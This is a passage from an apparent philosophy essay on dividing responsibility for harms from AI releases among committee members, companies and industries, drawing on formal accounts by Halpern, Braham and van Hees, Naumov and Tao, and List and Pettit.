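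However, being close to decisive is different from being responsible. Suppose Ana has five allies and five opponents. If she only votes, the result is 6–5 and her vote has a degree of 1. If she first persuades all five opponents, the result is 11–0 and the degree of her vote falls to 1/6, although she did more to get the model released. Recruiting helpers still dilutes responsibility, much as it did in the village.

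An example from Bernstein raises a different problem for the formula. Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two others owe him $300 each. None of them pays, and he loses his home. Bernstein considers the friends who owed $500 more responsible. But the formula gives all four a degree of 1/2, because for each friend there is at least one other friend whose payment would have made theirs decisive.

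Halpern himself calls the definition "naive" and mentions several alternatives. One replaces 1/(1 + *k*) with 1/2^*k*, which would reduce Ana's degree after an 11–0 vote from 1/6 to 1/32. He also discusses a vote in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three. The first could be a company's founder and the second an investor, both supporting a release.

If the founder and the investor must each cast all their votes the same way, the founder wins alone and the investor's degree of responsibility is 0. If they may split their votes, the investor would be decisive if the founder's votes were divided 4–4, so the investor's degree is 1/2. Another method counts how many of the eight possible changes to the founder's vote would make the investor decisive. Three would, so the degree is 3/8. The degree differs each time even though the investor did the same thing. Halpern is content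 for people to argue about which model fits the facts, since he thinks that is the right question.

### What the person believed

The degree of responsibility assumes all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

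For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose Ana expects a vote of either 6–5 or 11–0 if she votes yes, and considers them equally likely. Her degree of blame for the release is

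1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12,

or about 0.58. If she also believes that a released model has a 10% chance of seriously harming a patient, her degree of blame for such harm is about 0.06.

Her degree of blame may need to be calculated from the beliefs she should have had, rather than those she held. If she left a test report unread that put the risk at 60%, her degree of blame on the beliefs she should have had is about 0.35. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 on his actual beliefs, but quite high on the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Applying the definition therefore requires first deciding when ignorance is culpable.

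A degree of blame in this sense also differs from blameworthiness. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and they acknowledge that moral judgements seem to need both. If a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life, her degree of blame for the loss of the leg is 1, but she has done nothing wrong.

### Whether large numbers defeat individual responsibility

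In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if they made an appropriately autonomous choice, their conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They use a version of the NESS test for the causal condition. They describe each situation as a game, which specifies the people involved, what each can do, what follows from every combination of choices, and which outcomes each person prefers.

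They think others have been too quick to conclude that joint action can defeat individual responsibility in principle. One of their examples is the tragedy of the commons. Herders share a pasture, and each earns more by keeping a large herd, whatever the others do. Together the herds ruin the pasture, although no single herd is necessary or sufficient to ruin it.

The NESS test can still count each herd as a cause, because each may be a necessary part of some set of herds large enough to ruin the pasture. Herders' responsibility then depends partly on whether they could reasonably have kept fewer animals. A rich herder probably could have, but one with a hungry family perhaps could not. So two herders with equally large herds may differ in responsibility, and neither can escape it merely by pointing to the number of other herders.

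Ana satisfies these conditions if she voted freely and could have voted no without an unreasonable sacrifice. She could not have stopped the release alone, because the vote was 11–0, but she could have avoided being one of the people who released the model.

Braham and van Hees simplify greatly by assuming that everyone knows what would follow from each combination of choices and is uncertain only about what the others will choose. They present this as a first step towards a fuller theory. Carol and Dan did not know that her software and his tyres were dangerous together, and the makers of opaque systems are often in a similar position. The argument therefore shows that large numbers of contributors alone do not remove responsibility, but ignorance of how the contributions combine may still excuse someone.

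### Contributions too small to notice

Some contributions are so small that they seem to make no difference. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer turns up the current to every victim by one unit. Nobody can feel a single unit, but a thousand units cause agony. Every torturer can truthfully say that they made nobody perceptibly worse off.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, discusses what he calls the inefficacy argument, which holds that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from the act. A similar argument could arise in training AI. Suppose ten thousand people rate a chatbot's answers for its developer, and each carelessly gives top marks to one answer that encourages a user's delusions. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings, and it begins to encourage delusions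 regularly. If any one rater had been more careful, nobody would have noticed a difference.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, treats such cases as a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and so seem unable to condemn an act that makes no difference. He replies that there must be a threshold at which one more act changes the outcome, and that each act has some chance of crossing it. The blog Practical Ethics gives the example of buying a chicken, which will probably change nothing but might lead farmers to raise many more.

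Suppose the developer uses the average rating to choose between two versions of the chatbot, and the more flattering one would harm 500 people. If each careless rating has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tipping the choice toward it, the expected harm of each is 500/10,000, or 0.05 people harmed, which is a lot for a moment's inattention.

Nefsky, who replied to Kagan, doubts that expected harm can solve the problem. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that she distinguishes a tiny chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny difference. She draws on Mark Budolfson's argument that people may know enough about a supply chain's buffers to be confident that the threshold is far away. A rater might similarly know that the flattering version is well ahead. But few raters would know this, and those who don't can't use it as an excuse.

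There may also be no threshold, in which case no single contribution seems to make a difference. One reply is that if a thousand turns of a dial take a victim from no pain to agony, each turn must on average add a thousandth of the agony, so at least one turn must add pain, even if the victim cannot notice the difference. But this assumes that the victim is in an exact amount of pain at every setting. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* considers harms with no sharp cutoff, for which it may be indeterminate whether one contribution plays any causal role. The reply works better if a chatbot's advice kills people, because the number of deaths is a whole number and must go up at some point.

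Parfit's solution, as quoted in the New Statesman, was that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that are wrong together. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this contentious. One doubt is whether a torturer who turns one victim's dial from zero to 1,000 does nothing worse than one who adds a single undetectable unit for each of a thousand victims.

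Parfit's solution also needs an account of who acts together. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish what a person is to blame for (the scope of blameworthiness) from how much the person is to blame for it. They argue that the scope grows as people share intentions, influence each other and know what the others are doing, and that the number of people does not matter in itself. People with none of these links are to blame only for their own contributions, while people with the strongest possible links are each to blame for the whole harm.

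If the torturers planned the session together, each is therefore to blame for the agony and not just for one unit of current. The formula, however, would give each a degree of responsibility of only 1/101 if 900 units were the least that caused agony, because a hundred others would have to refrain before any one torturer was decisive. The ten thousand raters never met and did not intend the result, so each is to blame only for a careless rating. A manager at the developer who saw the pattern in all the ratings and trained the chatbot on them anyway would be to blame for much more.

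### What a formula cannot settle

Calculating each person's share of responsibility requires first deciding whose acts and omissions to include. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with Helen Beebee's "Queen of England problem". A man promises to water a plant but doesn't, and it dies. If his omission caused its death, the Queen's seems to have caused it too, since the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Braham and van Hees avoid this result by not including her as a player in their game-theoretic model.

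Leaving her out is sensible, but the obvious reason is that she never promised to water the plant. Deciding who contributed to the crash in the fog requires similar judgements. Carol's manager could have ordered more tests in fog, a regulator could have required them, and an engineer at a rival company could have sent a warning. Whether to include them depends on what each was supposed to do, so we have to settle part of the moral argument before calculating each contributor's share of responsibility.

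A greater causal contribution does not always bring more blame. Bernstein describes two friends who watch a mugging that they could have stopped only by acting together. One has a black belt in martial arts and the other is untrained and inept. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each would have been decisive if the other had stepped in. The black belt still seems more responsible, because he was better able to help.

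Ana's case shows the same thing about knowledge. Suppose she hid a bad test result from her ten colleagues, who would have voted no if they had seen it. Her vote still has a degree of 1/6. If we count hiding the result as a separate act, it has a degree of 1, because the release depended on it. But the degree would also be 1 if she had mislaid the result, even though she would then be much less to blame.

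## Decision procedures that leave nobody responsible

The voters in Ana's case at least voted for the release that did the harm. Under some group decision rules, a group can do something every member opposed, even though they all followed the rule and answered honestly.

### A release that every member opposed

Suppose a company asks Lena, Omar and Ruth to decide whether to release a medical chatbot. They vote on three safety questions rather than on the release itself, and the company releases the chatbot if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

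| | Is its advice safe? | Would monitoring catch failures? | Could the company withdraw it quickly? | Would this member release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Suppose a company's three-member committee decides whether to release a chatbot by voting separately on whether each of three safeguards is in place. Each member thinks a different safeguard is missing and would refuse the release, so a direct vote would go 3–0 against it. But each safeguard gets two yes votes, so the company releases the chatbot, and it harms a patient.

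This is a version of the discursive dilemma, in which majority opinions on connected questions lead to a conclusion that the members reject. The philosopher Philip Pettit used such cases to argue that a group can do something for which no individual is responsible. Lena thought the advice was unsafe and voted accordingly, and it is hard to see what else she should have done. Whether the company itself could be responsible depends on whether it is an agent.

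Unanimous opposition like this is rare. Suppose each member has a two-thirds chance of answering yes to each question, independently of everything else. The company then releases the chatbot 41% of the time. All three members oppose a release only if each votes no on exactly one question, and each on a different one. There are six such patterns, with a total probability of 6 × (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 2%. But the company releases the chatbot against the wishes of at least two members about 20% of the time, which is nearly half of all releases. In most of those cases, the third member wanted the release and can be asked why.

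Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), deny that the discursive dilemma leaves nobody responsible. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and had an alternative that was less likely to make them a cause of it. Lena could have voted no on all three questions. Monitoring would then have received only Ruth's yes, and the company would have refused the release. Omar and Ruth could each have stopped it the same way. The members escape responsibility only if it would have been wrong for them to vote against their real opinions.

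On a safety committee, misreporting a judgment may well be wrong. If Lena reports that the monitoring is inadequate when she thinks it is fine, engineers may spend a month repairing something that works, and anyone who later consults the record will be misled. She could have objected honestly, by telling the others that she opposed the release or by asking for a final vote on it. She is partly to blame if she saw where the rule was leading and kept quiet. That would not apply if the members filled in separate forms and learned the result from the news, but whoever wrote the rule must then explain why it had no final vote.

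Under some rules, even dishonest voting would not help. Suppose the committee votes on whether the chatbot tends to give dangerous advice and whether it has a strict filter. The company releases the chatbot if the two answers are both yes or both no, because a dangerous chatbot needs a filter and a harmless one is more useful without it. All three members answer yes to both questions, and the filter then blocks an urgent warning a patient needed.

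Omar did not know how the others would vote. If they were split on the danger, denying it would have prevented the release if they agreed that there was a filter, but caused the release if they agreed that there was none. Every other vote he could have cast has a similar drawback, so none was clearly safer than the one he chose. The same is true of Lena and Ruth.

This cannot happen under majority voting if a yes always counts in favour of release. Voting no throughout is then the safest way to oppose release, and the company can release the chatbot only if some members did not vote that way. The company could therefore remove the problem by asking members only whether the filter suits the danger. The members could also discuss their votes beforehand, so that each knew which vote would make a difference.

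### Voids and fragmentation

Braham and van Hees proved a general result about such procedures that covers the features of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Suppose the committee can release the chatbot to the public, release it to doctors only, or not release it. If it chooses public release, one feature of the outcome is that the chatbot was released at all, and another is that the committee did not choose the doctors-only option.

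A responsibility void occurs when the outcome has a feature for which nobody is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A dictator is someone who can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

An example adapted from Braham and van Hees's hiring committee shows fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Lena votes to release a chatbot to the public, Omar to release it only to doctors, and Ruth not to release it. As chair, Lena breaks the tie in favour of public release. Omar is responsible for the chatbot being released at all, because he could have voted with Ruth. Ruth is not responsible for that, but she is responsible for the doctors-only option losing, because she could have voted with Omar. Lena is responsible both for the chatbot being released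 and for the doctors-only option losing.

The theorem says that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that rules out both voids and fragmentation has a dictator. A group without a dictator can therefore rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Without voids, every feature of an outcome has somebody responsible for it. Without fragmentation, everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features. So anyone who is responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them.
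2. People who do everything they can for an option are not responsible for its defeat. By step 1, if it loses, they are responsible for nothing.
3. One of the options that people backed must therefore win, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for anything. Braham and van Hees also show that if a group gets its option while everyone else backs other options, it can always get that option. Such a group is decisive for it.
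4. Take the smallest group that is decisive for public release, and suppose it has several members, including Lena. She switches to doctors only, the rest of the group still backs public release, and everyone outside the group backs no release. Public release cannot win, or a smaller group would be decisive for it. No release cannot win either, or the outsiders would be decisive for it while the group was decisive for public release. So doctors only wins, and Lena alone is decisive for it.
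5. Now Lena backs public release and everyone else backs no release. The others cannot win, because Lena can always secure doctors only. So public release wins, and she alone is decisive for it, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest group had several members.
6. For each option, then, a single person is decisive. Two people cannot both be able to force different options, so it is the same person every time, and that person is a dictator.

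The theorem requires three outcomes, so it does not cover a plain vote for or against release. In such a vote, everyone who voted for a harmful release is responsible for it on Braham and van Hees's account, and there is no void, fragmentation or dictator. Even with three options, the theorem shows only that some combination of choices and expectations leads to a void or to fragmentation, not how often this happens. Any grouping of outcomes also counts as a feature in the theorem, even one nobody cares about, although the proof does not need all of these groupings.

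Braham and van Hees think fragmentation is usually the best of the three, because dictators concentrate power and voids may let culpable managers off. They still see drawbacks. It is hard to say whether Omar or Ruth is more responsible when they are responsible for different things, and people may be responsible for results they opposed. On this account, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore. Ruth is in a similar position, since she wanted no release and helped to defeat the safer one. Criticizing her for that seems fair if she could see the tie coming. In a company, fragmentation often just reflects the division of work, and a patient can ask the security team about security and the doctors about doses.

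Responsibility voids also occur where there is no committee. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a safer choice. Two technicians could cause a serious accident in the same way if each restores half of a hospital's system from a backup and they choose different versions. They could avoid this by agreeing on the version beforehand, and it would help to make this somebody's job.

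### Elected dictators

Naumov and Tao (2025) use a stricter definition of responsibility in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, which considers procedures where people act in turn and can see what the others have done. They count a person as responsible for the outcome if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more people meet this condition.

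They also broaden the idea of a dictator to include someone who gains control partway through. In an elected dictatorship, whatever course the process takes, someone at some point becomes able to bring about any of the possible outcomes. The others may have chosen this person deliberately, or the person may have gained that power as the options narrowed.

Naumov and Tao prove that any procedure free of diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But a procedure with a dictator from the start can still diffuse responsibility, as the American procedure for passing laws shows. Congress is a dictator from the start because it can reject a bill, or pass it and override the president's veto. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's defeat, because the president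 could have signed it.

A similar theorem holds for gaps, which are cases where nobody meets the condition for being responsible. If the decision is yes or no and everyone can see the earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

Suppose a safety team votes on a release as a single body, and the chief executive decides only if the team approves. If both approve, responsibility is diffused, because each could have prevented the release. If the team refuses, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody is responsible for the refusal in this sense. The team could not have guaranteed a release, since the chief executive might have refused, and the chief executive never got to decide.

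An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the dictator could have chosen the other answer. Conversely, a procedure with no gaps must be an elected dictatorship. This follows from the fact that if one person can guarantee an answer, nobody else can guarantee the opposite answer at the same moment. If nobody is a dictator at some point, there is at least one answer that no single person can then prevent. If the process can finish without a dictator, it can also finish with an answer that nobody was able to prevent at any stage.

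The equivalence fails when there is a third option. Suppose Lena can either cancel the chatbot or pass it to Omar, who must then choose between releasing it to the public and releasing it only to doctors. Lena could have prevented a cancellation by passing it on, and Omar could have prevented either kind of release by choosing the other. There is no gap, but nobody ever controls all three options, because Lena cannot guarantee a public release and Omar cannot cancel.

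The result is also weaker when people lack information. Gaps are ruled out if somebody always ends up knowing how to bring about either answer. Somebody must at least end up with the power to do so, but that power is not enough without the knowledge. Suppose an engineer secretly decides which of two buttons releases the chatbot, and a manager must press one. The manager could have produced either result but did not know how, and the engineer did not know which button the manager would press, so neither could knowingly have guaranteed a different result. A manager choosing between two settings of an opaque system may be in much the same position.

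Naumov and Tao's definition is too strict for a general account of responsibility. They mention that a majority vote on paper ballots avoids diffusion without creating a dictator. It does so because no voter can guarantee the result, so by their definition nobody is ever responsible for it. If Lena, Omar and Ruth all voted to release a chatbot they knew to be dangerous, each could say that the other two would have outvoted them. Thompson rejected this excuse, and on Braham and van Hees's account all three are responsible. The 2025 theorems establish when somebody had sole control over an outcome, but people can be to blame without sole control.

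### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, apply this kind of reasoning to groups of people and AI agents. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among everyone involved:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
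- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

They claim that no division can satisfy all four if the AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and are in a feedback loop with people. In one example, a diagnostic model passes its output to a treatment model, the treatment model advises a physician, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model.

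They score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The treatment model's score is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. If *a* is the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, they argue that nobody in a loop can foresee certain outcomes of it with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − *a*. People outside the loop get no share because they did not affect these outcomes. If the smallest loop has *n* members, its shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever

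*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold, called the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.67 for a loop of three, so the hospital is well below it. A group of trading agents in another example scores 0.62. If its score rose to 0.70, each member of a loop of three could bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, and a tenth would belong to nobody.

The argument depends on the completeness axiom, which treats responsibility as a fixed sum to be shared out. Anyone who agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility is not a fixed sum can reject the axiom and avoid the conclusion. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom that requires the shares to reach only some lower total. If that total is a half, the threshold for a loop of three rises to 0.83. But if blame is not a sum, there is no reason to require any total. Shares of compensation do have to add up to a fixed total, but the law can make a company pay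 for harm it could not foresee, so the foreseeability bound need not apply to compensation.

The foreseeability bound is also hard to accept. Suppose a hunter fires at a distant hiker with a one in ten chance of hitting him, and hits. The bound limits the hunter's share of responsibility to 0.1, but completeness requires all shares to add up to 1, and nobody else was involved. The axioms therefore conflict even without an AI or a feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be fully divided in groups without such loops, but their argument assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the only probability is 0.1. The bound would also limit the maker of the chatbot that fails once in a million conversations to a millionth of the responsibility for a failure that a cheap filter would have prevented.

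The agents' autonomy also doesn't rule out foresight, because an outcome can be very likely even if nobody can predict what each agent will do. A hospital may be almost certain that some patient will receive a wrong dose this year, however independently its AI agents behave.

The formula also seems to imply, oddly, that a company could restore accountability by adding a clerk to the decision process. Three participants with a limit of 0.3 each cannot cover the whole responsibility, but four can, because 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. AI agents can hold shares too, so the total might reach 1 with most of it assigned to software. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they note that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

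Their practical advice does not depend on the theorem. They suggest preventing AI agents from observing and adapting to human reviewers' responses while a decision is being made. A reviewer can then judge a fixed proposal and has a better chance of foreseeing the effects of approving it.

### Giving someone the power to refuse

When people take turns making a yes-or-no decision, removing every responsibility gap requires somebody to end up with full control. To ensure that somebody could have stopped a harmful release, one named person needs only the power to refuse it, not the power to force it through. If the safety team says no first, there may be nobody who could have guaranteed a yes, but people who wanted the chatbot can still ask the team for its reasons.

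The choice of rule also affects how often the company releases anything. The table keeps the earlier assumption that each member independently has a two-thirds chance of answering yes to each question.

| Rule | Chance of release | Who can be sure of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each question | 41% | No single member |
| Majority on each question, and Lena can refuse | 21% | Lena |
| Majority on the release itself | 21% | No single member |
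| Lena decides alone | 30% | Lena |
| Every member can refuse | 3% | Each member |

Real members would agree more often because they look at the same evidence, so the differences would be smaller. But the table shows the rough effect of a veto. Giving one to Lena halves the number of releases, and some of those she blocks would have helped patients safely. Giving one to everyone nearly stops releases. It also diffuses responsibility in Naumov and Tao's sense, though if responsibility is not a fixed sum, this need not make anyone less to blame.

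The power to refuse can also distort the judgement of the person who has it. If people blame Lena for harmful releases but never for keeping useful products from patients, she has a reason to refuse too often. Her colleagues may check less carefully because they expect her to catch their mistakes. If the chief executive can dismiss her for refusing, her power is only formal, and her role mainly gives the company somebody to blame. If Lena decided alone, the company would also lose the benefit of what Omar and Ruth know, which is one of Braham and van Hees's objections to dictators.

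Lena also needs to see how the others voted. If she saw only a summary showing that the chatbot had passed on all three questions, she would have a good excuse for approving it, even if all her colleagues wanted to refuse.

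## Whether a company, or an AI system, can itself be responsible

People may want to blame the company itself when it releases a chatbot that every member of its safety committee opposed. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defends this kind of blame, building on List's work with Philip Pettit. One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company careless at every level, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster.

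The company was not necessarily guilty just because no individual was. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre and some get hurt in the crush, perhaps no pedestrian is responsible, and neither is the crowd. List calls it wishful thinking to expect a group to be responsible whenever no individual is. He needs an independent reason to hold the ferry company responsible, and he looks for one in the conditions that any responsible agent must meet.

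### When an organisation is an agent

List and Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to pursue those goals. Even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way. So do firms, whose behaviour economists explain by assuming they want profits and have beliefs about their markets.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's intentions was only a metaphor. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that most workers are. List accepts this for the working class, which has no way of making decisions as a group, but not for firms. He argues that social scientists have to treat firms as agents to explain what they do, and that we believe in physical forces for the same sort of reason. This argument is not conclusive, because a useful description of firms might still be a fiction.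 *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the rival view that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, as when the law declares that it will treat them as having intentions.

A better reason to reject Quinton's translation is that a company's judgements can differ from those of its members. The votes of Lena, Omar and Ruth committed their company to a release that they all opposed, and a direct vote on the release would have contradicted their votes on the other questions. List reports that the problem is general, because no democratic group can always follow the majority on several connected questions and stay consistent. Compromise has a similar effect. If half the directors want a six-month delay and half want none, they may settle on three months. That is then the company's decision, although no director thinks it is the right length.

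Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since a thermostat is an agent but is not responsible for what it does. For List and Pettit, an organisation is "fit to be held responsible" if it also meets the agency, knowledge and control conditions. To meet the agency condition, it must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and let them guide what it does. To meet the control condition, it must have alternatives, and which one it chooses must depend on its own judgement. The knowledge condition is much the same as for a person.

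### An AI company with a safety framework

Suppose an AI company publishes a safety framework in which it promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards pass certain tests. A release procedure sets out who runs the tests, who may object and who decides.

The company's beliefs are the findings it has formally accepted. For example, Anthropic judged in August 2026 that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that is the company's position whatever individual employees think. The framework sets out the company's goals, and the company acts on its beliefs and goals through the release procedure.

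Moral agency requires more than following a list of rules. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions compliance departments and ethics committees as signs that a company can respond to such reasons. An ethics committee that has never changed a release is weak evidence of this ability. A good test is what happens when an employee raises a danger that the company's rules do not cover, such as a chatbot that encourages suicidal users. The company can act on moral reasons if somebody has to consider the objection and can change the decision. A release form with boxes only for the listed dangers leaves no way to raise the objection.

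A company may meet the knowledge condition even when none of its employees does. One team might know that the safeguards fail in very long conversations, while another knows that hospital patients tend to have them. Neither team can foresee that patients will often run into the failure, but the company has both reports and could put them together.

The framework controlled the release only if the company would have held the model back had the results been bad. If the company would have released it anyway, some other judgement controlled the release, perhaps that a competitor was about to get ahead, so the company is hardly cleared. A company under commercial pressure still has options, as does the lorry driver whose dispatcher threatens to fire him.

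A company with no way of taking moral reasons into account fails the agency condition, so the worst-run companies might escape blame. To avoid this, List suggests that the law should license powerful organisations in high-stakes work only if they can show that they meet the conditions. Under such a law, the ferry company would have had to reform or stop running ferries. Where no such law exists, people can still blame those who set up a dangerous business without a process for considering objections.

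### Objections to blaming a company

Many people hesitate to blame a company because it feels no guilt. List agrees that companies have no conscious experience, because he thinks consciousness requires dense internal feedback like that in the human cortex, which organisations lack. He infers that companies have no rights except those that serve the interests of people and perhaps animals, but he does not infer that they have no responsibilities. Sparrow's argument that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer would apply to companies too.

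A company cannot feel remorse, and how much this matters depends on what guilt is for. A guilty person typically admits the wrong, makes amends and behaves differently afterwards. A company can do the same by publishing what went wrong, compensating patients and rewriting its release procedure. But those who think that only a being capable of remorse deserves blame should conclude that companies are not blameworthy. Companies would still be answerable, because giving reasons does not require feelings.

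A second complaint is that fines hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a court fines an AI company, a pension fund may lose money and a receptionist may lose her job. But a penalty can hurt people without implying that they are to blame, as when a burglar's children suffer because he goes to prison. Shareholders also profit when risky releases go well. The receptionist has a stronger complaint, which is a reason to choose penalties carefully. List mentions restrictions on what a company may do. A ban on selling medical chatbots, for example, would at least target the activity that caused the harm.

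Blaming the company might also let its managers off, especially if a settlement ends the investigation, since executives who ignored warnings can then keep their jobs while shareholders pay. But List and Pettit hold companies responsible in addition to individuals. If Zimmerman is right that responsibility is not a fixed sum, blaming the company does not reduce the blame its managers deserve. List sometimes writes as if individuals' shares of responsibility add up to a total that falls short of the harm. His view does not need this assumption, because a company can be to blame for something that no member is to blame for, such as operating for years without any way for warnings to reach the board.

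### When members share the responsibility

A company's act is not automatically an act of its members, just as the muscles that move a pen do not themselves sign the contract. List uses a comparison of this kind, and also quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if an organised group is responsible for failing to do something, it does not follow that a particular member is responsible. A full description of the group must include how it makes decisions as well as who belongs to it.

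Unlike muscles, employees are agents themselves, so they can be responsible for their own parts. For List, this depends on whether they knowingly and voluntarily played one of three roles. Some people, such as the executive who orders a release, carry out the group's decision. Others authorise it, as directors, owners and even regulators may. Others, such as the founders who wrote the release procedure, designed the organisation. A payroll clerk plays none of these roles, although the company could not operate without a payroll. An engineer who uploads the model after seeing only a reassuring summary helps to carry out the decision, but not knowingly in the relevant sense.

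### An industry without a common procedure

Many people worry less about any one company than about a race in which each AI company cuts corners because the others do. The industry as a whole has no board or release procedure, so it is not a group agent.

Held distinguished organised groups from random collections of people, and argued that if a random collection is responsible for something, each person in it is responsible. By that reasoning, blaming "the industry" means blaming every company in it. Held also thought that strangers could be responsible for failing to act together when any reasonable person could see what was needed, and for failing to organise themselves when what was needed was unclear. Each AI company may say that it cannot slow down alone because the others would carry on. On Held's view, that is a reason to seek an agreement, and a company that refuses even to discuss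 one is at fault for refusing. The argument is stronger for AI companies than for strangers, because the companies know one another and have had years to talk.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins distinguishes what a loose group can cause from what it can be blamed for or obliged to do. In her example, the patch of plastic waste in the Pacific would exist without any particular manufacturer, but not without plastic users as a whole, so they can collectively be its cause. Similarly, the AI race might continue if one company left but would end if they all did. But only something that can weigh reasons and decide can have a duty, and an industry cannot do this. Collins argues that the industry cannot deserve blame either, because people are to blame for doing something only if they had a duty not to do it.

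This leaves a gap in blame for the race as a whole, and a gap in duty because nobody has a duty to end it. Collins would still blame individual members for making themselves part of a group that does harm. The companies could also create a body with the power to bind them all, and that body would be an agent that can have duties. It would have only the powers its members allowed it, a weakness she notes in organisations set up by states.

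In a 2006 article on sweatshops, Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in processes that produce injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change them. Her account does not rely on a group agent. It includes manufacturers, states, consumers and even the exploited workers, though what each must do depends on their position and power. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Young's account to AI. She draws on field research by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, who found people in East Africa and South-East Asia preparing training data on short contracts, with long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. She also adopts Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people share a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them publicly and make sure that somebody takes on the task of solving them.

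A duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to others. Linking the duty to power helps, since a chief executive who can telephone rivals then has more to do than a user who can only complain. Young does not blame a data worker who could lose her job by speaking up, though giving her any share of the duty may still sound harsh. But forward-looking responsibility is not completely separate from blame, because a powerful executive who does nothing about a known injustice year after year is to blame for failing to act.

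### Responsibility without fault across a network

Harm can also emerge when people, organisations and programs interact, even if each step is harmless in itself. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a way to assign responsibility in such cases without asking what anybody intended. We identify everyone who causally contributed to the harm, treat each as fully responsible by default, and repeat this until the results are acceptable. Anyone can escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved. Everyone must know the rule beforehand, so that they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another.

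Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch rulings. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast responsible, because any of them could easily have broken up the row. The law also allowed three boats to moor side by side on one river. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily have moved.

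Floridi calls his procedure back propagation, after the method used to train neural networks, but the analogy is loose. That method adjusts each weight according to its own effect, whereas Floridi's default makes everyone equally and fully responsible. The boat case shows why the default needs correcting, because the court asked who could have put things right, which brings back the control condition. Floridi accepts such corrections, allowing responsibility to vary with people's ability to avoid the outcome.

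He also concedes that his rule can be unfair to people who could have done nothing, and that it may make careful people too careful while reckless ones rely on them. He replies that the rule exists to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. In an AI race, it would give companies a reason to police one another, for instance by refusing to supply computing power to a reckless rival. The rule has some appeal as a way of assigning forward-looking responsibility or liability, but it does not show that a company that took every precaution deserves blame.

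### Whether AI systems could qualify

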